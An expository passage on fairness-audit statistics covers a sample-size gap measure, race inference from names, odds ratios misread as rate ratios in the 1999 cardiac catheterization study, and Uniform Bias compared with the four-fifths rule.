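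### Measuring a gap by the sample needed to detect it

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose measuring a gap by how many people a statistical test would need to detect it. A smaller number means a larger gap. For two groups with rates p and q, they use

N = ½ × [z / (arcsin√p − arcsin√q)]²,

where z depends on the chosen significance level and power, the probability of detecting a real gap. Changing these settings multiplies every N by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. With the settings that match their published results, z is 2.93.

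They designed the measure for error rates, but it works equally well for labels. In COMPAS, detecting the racial gap in high scores would take about 370 records from each race among men and about 5,200 among women. Detecting a gap between rates of 1% and 11% takes 76 people in each group, while detecting one between 45% and 55% takes 427. A ten-point gap is therefore larger by this measure when the label is rare, as it is by a ratio. The gap between 1% and 2% is small by this measure, though not by a ratio, because detecting it takes about 2,460 people in each group.

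Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared the measures using published results for five face-recognition algorithms. On Asian faces, one algorithm had the largest difference in error rates between women and men (14.8 percentage points) but the smallest ratio (1.73). It ranked as the least fair by the difference, the fairest by the ratio and the second fairest by the sample size.

The measure takes the observed rates as given, so it doesn't correct for small groups. For a group of 10 with no labels, compared with a rate of 20% elsewhere, N is about 20. An auditor can compare this with the group's size and see that 10 people are too few to reliably detect a gap that large, even if it is real. The paper covers only two groups but suggests that the approach could extend to intersectional ones.

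### When race is inferred from names

Some datasets don't record race, so researchers estimate it from people's names and addresses. The standard method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) extends this method to groups and countries without tables of names by race, using lists of typical names that a language model can generate.

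They also show that assigning each person to the most likely group shrinks the measured gap. If the label doesn't depend on a person's name once we know their race and location, then within each location

measured difference = true difference × (1 − e₁ − e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of people wrongly assigned to each of the two groups. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 20%, and a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other. The measured rates are then 28% and 22%. The difference falls from ten points to six, and the odds ratio from 1.71 to 1.38.

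Florida's voter file includes self-reported race, so Chasalow and colleagues could check the assignments against it. Choosing each voter's most likely group overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the black share by 0.8.

Using probabilities still gives biased results if the probabilities are inaccurate. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives this bias for a range of fairness measures and offers two parameters that an auditor can vary to find a plausible range for it. For intersectional groups, errors in assigning people to groups can make a gap look smaller, while sampling noise makes the largest gap look bigger. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel out.

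## What people conclude from the number

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measure if they mistake it for another one. Most often, they treat an odds ratio as a ratio of rates and read 0.6 as "40% less likely". The error is small when the label is rare but large when it is common. Ratios and differences of rates are easier to put into words, but people react differently to the same gap depending on whether it is presented as a ratio or a difference.

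### Converting an odds ratio to a ratio of rates

Let p be the reference group's rate, and let OR be the other group's odds divided by the reference group's odds. Then

ratio of rates = OR / (1 − p + p × OR).

When p is close to 0, the denominator is close to 1 and the two ratios nearly match. As p approaches 1, the denominator approaches OR, so the ratio of rates approaches 1 whatever the odds ratio is. For an odds ratio of 0.6, the formula gives:

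| Reference group's rate | Other group's rate | Ratio of rates | How much less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.60 | 40% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 | 38% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.75 | 25% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 0.94 | 6% |
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.99 | 0.7% |

Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of rates always exaggerates the gap, because the odds ratio is further from 1 whenever the groups differ. In the Adult dataset, the odds ratio for a low income is 3.58 for women relative to men. Someone who misread it this way would report that women were more than three times as likely as men to have a low income, when they are 1.28 times as likely.

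The conversion requires the reference group's rate, so it doesn't work for data sampled by label at unknown fractions. For a conditional odds ratio, the auditor needs the reference group's rate in each stratum.

### The catheterization study

*The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) is the best-known example of this mistake. The researchers showed 720 primary care physicians a recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. There were eight actors, one for each combination of race (black or white), sex and age (55 or 70), and they read the same scripts in identical gowns. The researchers also varied the type of pain, the patient's risk level and the result of a stress test. This made 144 cases, and each physician saw one at random. The researchers asked whether the physician would refer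 the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it.

The physicians referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. They also referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the black patients. The ratio of rates was therefore 0.93 in both comparisons, but the paper's abstract included only the odds ratios, which were both 0.6.

Many readers took this to mean that physicians were 40% less likely to refer black patients and women. A trade newsletter, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), reported that women received 60% as many referrals as men, and black women 40% as many as white men. Some journalists avoided the mistake because the paper gave the rates in a table. According to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, a digest of health news, the Philadelphia Inquirer gave the rates as 91% and 85% and noted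 that black women accounted for most of the difference.

In July 1999, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a critique in the same journal, which Dartmouth Medical School summarised in *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999). They objected to the exaggerated size of the gap, and also to comparing all black patients with all white patients and all women with all men. White men, black men and white women had the same referral rate. The counts below follow from this finding and the percentages in the original paper.

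| Patients | Referrals out of 180 | Rate | Odds ratio to white men (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 163 | 90.6% | 1.0 |
| Black men | 163 | 90.6% | 1.0 |
| White women | 163 | 90.6% | 1.0 |
| Black women | 142 | 78.9% | 0.4 |

The odds ratios of 0.6 came from a model that assumed separate effects of race and sex. For black women, this model multiplies the two, which gives 0.36, close to the 0.4 in the table. But it also puts the odds for black men and white women at 0.6 times those for white men, when the odds were the same in all three groups. Schulman and colleagues also fit a second model with an interaction, and they reported its result for black women in the abstract. The interaction narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.06), and they still concluded that race and sex "independently influence" how physicians manage chest pain.

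The study had drawn wide attention by then. California Healthline reported that the White House had held meetings about it and that there was talk of congressional hearings. The journal's editors accepted responsibility for the misunderstanding and wrote that the evidence of racism and sexism in the study "was overstated". Schulman and colleagues conceded that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists replied that the gap for black women mattered regardless of how it was reported.

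Switching to ratios of rates didn't settle how serious that gap was. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Overstated Racism, Heart Disease Link, Journal Says* gave the corrected figures, with black patients and women each 7% less likely to be referred and black women 13% less likely. However, the physicians declined to refer 38 of the 180 black women and 17 of the 180 patients in each of the other groups, so black women were 2.2 times as likely to go without a referral.

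Which ratio is more relevant depends on whether a missing referral is a harm. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch thought the study had no basis for assuming that catheterization was always the best care. According to the Inquirer, Schulman said that every patient should have been referred based on their symptoms. If Schulman was right, 2.2 better describes the gap for black women, and "13% less likely" understates it.

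### Odds ratios in medical journals

Medical researchers often misinterpret odds ratios in their own papers. *Effect size reporting among prominent health journals* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sampled 400 articles that used odds ratios, 100 from each of four journals. In 306 of them, the text gave an odds ratio, or just its direction, without explaining the size of the effect in words. The other 94 explained it, but 54 of those (57%) did so incorrectly at least once, usually by treating the odds ratio as a ratio of rates.

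One article reported that households that had learned about chickens at a seminar were "8.3 times more likely" to know about a vaccine. But 78.2% of the other households knew about it, so the ratio of the two rates couldn't have been more than 1.28. Chu and colleagues put it at 1.24. In another article, a risk reported as 100.7 times as high was actually about 45 times as high.

The 57% figure measures incorrect wording, not how far that wording misled anyone. Chu and colleagues classify "50% more likely" as an incorrect description of an odds ratio of 1.5, even for a rare outcome, when it would be nearly right. Their study is especially relevant to conditional odds ratios because they sampled only articles that adjusted for other variables. Readers can compare a raw odds ratio with the groups' rates if the article gives them, but they can't check an adjusted odds ratio so simply. Chu and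 colleagues suggest that editors ask authors to report relative and absolute risks as well.

### Experiments with ratios and rates

A ratio of rates is easier to put into words, but it also leaves out how common the outcome is. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested what readers assume when they see only a ratio. In March 2019, the BBC News website published two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One reported that people who ate more mushrooms had a 50% lower chance of the condition. The other gave the rates, 9 in 100 for those who ate more and 19 in 100 for those who ate fewer.

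The analysis covered 1,093 readers who completed a survey. The researchers asked 189 of those who had seen only the ratio to estimate the two rates. Their median estimates were 9 and 17 in 100, close to the true values, but individual readers were often far off, with median errors of 11 in 100 for the higher rate and 6 in 100 for the lower. Readers who had seen the rates and only had to remember them had median errors of zero. They found the story as interesting and as easy to understand as the other readers did.

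Unsurprisingly, people remember numbers better than they guess them. The more useful results are how much the guesses varied and that including the rates had no apparent drawback. About 80% of the participants had a university degree, so other readers might find both versions harder. The accuracy of the median guess may also depend on the topic, since readers of an audit may have little idea how often a company hires its applicants.

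Differences can be ambiguous too. Farmer and colleagues asked readers who had seen the rates how large the reduction was, then realised that both 53% and 10 percentage points were reasonable answers. Reporting Adult's mean difference as "20%" can cause the same confusion, because women's rate is 20 percentage points lower than men's but 64% lower in relative terms.

The choice between a ratio and a difference also affects decisions. Farmer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction in risk, but only 15% when they saw it in absolute terms. In another, 94% of doctors considered a drug effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% when they saw the same benefit as a difference of two percentage points.

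Choosing the opposite label can have an even larger effect. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, researchers asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman deciding whether to take a drug. When the drug would halve her risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years, 68% would take it. When it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% would. Both questions describe a fall in risk from 2% to 1%. But only the second question gave the rates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving them from the effect of switching labels.

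An auditor has the same choice with the employer in the earlier example, which rejects 2% of women and 1% of men. Readers will probably react very differently to a doubled rejection rate than to hiring rates of 98% and 99%.

### Calculating with odds

Odds can be difficult even without a second group to compare. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, asked 329 medical and psychology students how likely a person with a positive test was to have a virus. Each student worked on one version of the problem that gave counts, such as 10 infected people out of 1,000, and another that gave odds of 10 to 990 and the eightfold increase in those odds after a positive result.

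When the problem used counts, 36.2% of the students answered correctly, compared with 21.6% when it used odds. In about a third of the wrong answers with odds, only the first number was correct. For example, some students answered 80 to 920 instead of 80 to 990, as if the total had to remain 1,000. Students also rated the odds version as harder to understand.

When a second test was also positive, students succeeded more often with the odds version (10.6% against 4.9%) because they only had to multiply by eight again. The experiment was about diagnosis, so it doesn't directly show how people interpret a gap between groups. But it suggests that odds can be useful for a calculation and still be a poor way to present the result.

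### Contradictory thresholds

Some readers only want to know whether a gap is acceptable. An auditor can answer by comparing a measure with a threshold, but different measures can give different answers. The table below adds four cases to the two from Oswald, Dunleavy and Shaw discussed earlier, and includes the Uniform Bias values that Scarone and colleagues calculated. The group makes up 10% of the people in every row.

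| Group's rate | Everyone else's rate | Impact ratio | Odds ratio | Uniform Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.2% | 50.2% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 8.2% | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 45.5% | 50.5% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 5.5% | 10.5% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 41% | 51% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

With rates of 41% and 51%, the impact ratio is 0.804, which just passes the four-fifths rule. Scarone and colleagues treat the odds ratio of 0.67 as evidence of adverse impact, so the two measures lead to different conclusions. They don't treat the odds ratio of 0.79 in the second row as such evidence, so their implied cutoff is between 0.67 and 0.79.

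The disagreement comes from the cutoffs, since both measures use the same two rates. An impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.78 when the other group's rate is 10%, 0.67 when it is 50%, and 0.29 when it is 90%, so no single cutoff for the odds ratio can match the four-fifths rule. If an auditor used 0.8 for both measures, the odds ratio would always be the stricter test.

Scarone and colleagues argue that the Uniform Bias of 0.18 supports the conclusion drawn from the odds ratio. But their argument assumes that anything up to 10% is acceptable, which they give as an example of a limit that experts might set. The next table compares that limit with the four-fifths rule for groups of different sizes.

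| Group's share of the people | Uniform Bias when the impact ratio is 0.8 | Impact ratio when Uniform Bias is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.47 |

For a group that makes up 10% of the people, a 10% limit on Uniform Bias is equivalent to requiring an impact ratio of at least 0.89. This is stricter than the four-fifths rule, so the gap between 41% and 51% fails. In all six examples, a 20% limit would give the same results as the four-fifths rule, while a 10% limit gives the same results as an odds ratio cutoff of 0.8. Uniform Bias therefore can't settle the disagreement without a separate reason for choosing one of these limits.

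The catheterization study gives equally mixed results. The impact ratio for black women compared with the other patients is 0.87, which would pass the four-fifths rule, while the odds ratio calculated from the counts is 0.39. Black women's Uniform Bias is 0.0998, just within the 10% limit, and one fewer referral would have put it over. If the auditor instead compared non-referral rates, the lower rate would be only 0.45 times the higher one.

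### Whether Uniform Bias is easier to interpret

Scarone and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no other measure has as clear a quantitative interpretation as Uniform Bias. They interpret it as the share of expected labels that are missing, and this interpretation is exact. If referrals had been independent of race and sex, we would expect about 158 of the 180 black women to be referred. In fact 142 were, which is about 16 fewer, or 10% below the expected number.

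If physicians had referred black women at the same rate as the other patients, they would have referred 163 of them, 21 more than they did. Uniform Bias gives a lower count, 16, because it keeps the total number of referrals fixed, so each of the other three groups would lose about five. The count of 21 would be more useful unless hospitals could perform only a limited number of catheterizations.

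Readers could also mistake Uniform Bias for a comparison between groups. In Adult, women are 64% less likely than men to have a high income, but readers might take the Uniform Bias of 0.55 to mean that they are 55% less likely. For a group with a below-average rate, this mistake always makes the gap look smaller than it is, and the error increases with the group's share of the data.

Uniform Bias also leaves out how common the label is, just as the 50% in the BBC story left out how common the condition was. Two rows of the threshold examples have the same value, 0.18, and readers who saw only that value would probably vary widely in their guesses about the groups' rates.

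None of the experiments described here included Uniform Bias, so they can't show whether people understand it better than the alternatives. A direct test would give randomly chosen readers different summaries of the same table, then ask them to estimate each group's rate and the number of people affected. It should include groups of several sizes, because a reader who mistakes Uniform Bias for a gap between groups will be nearly right about a small group but badly wrong about a large one.
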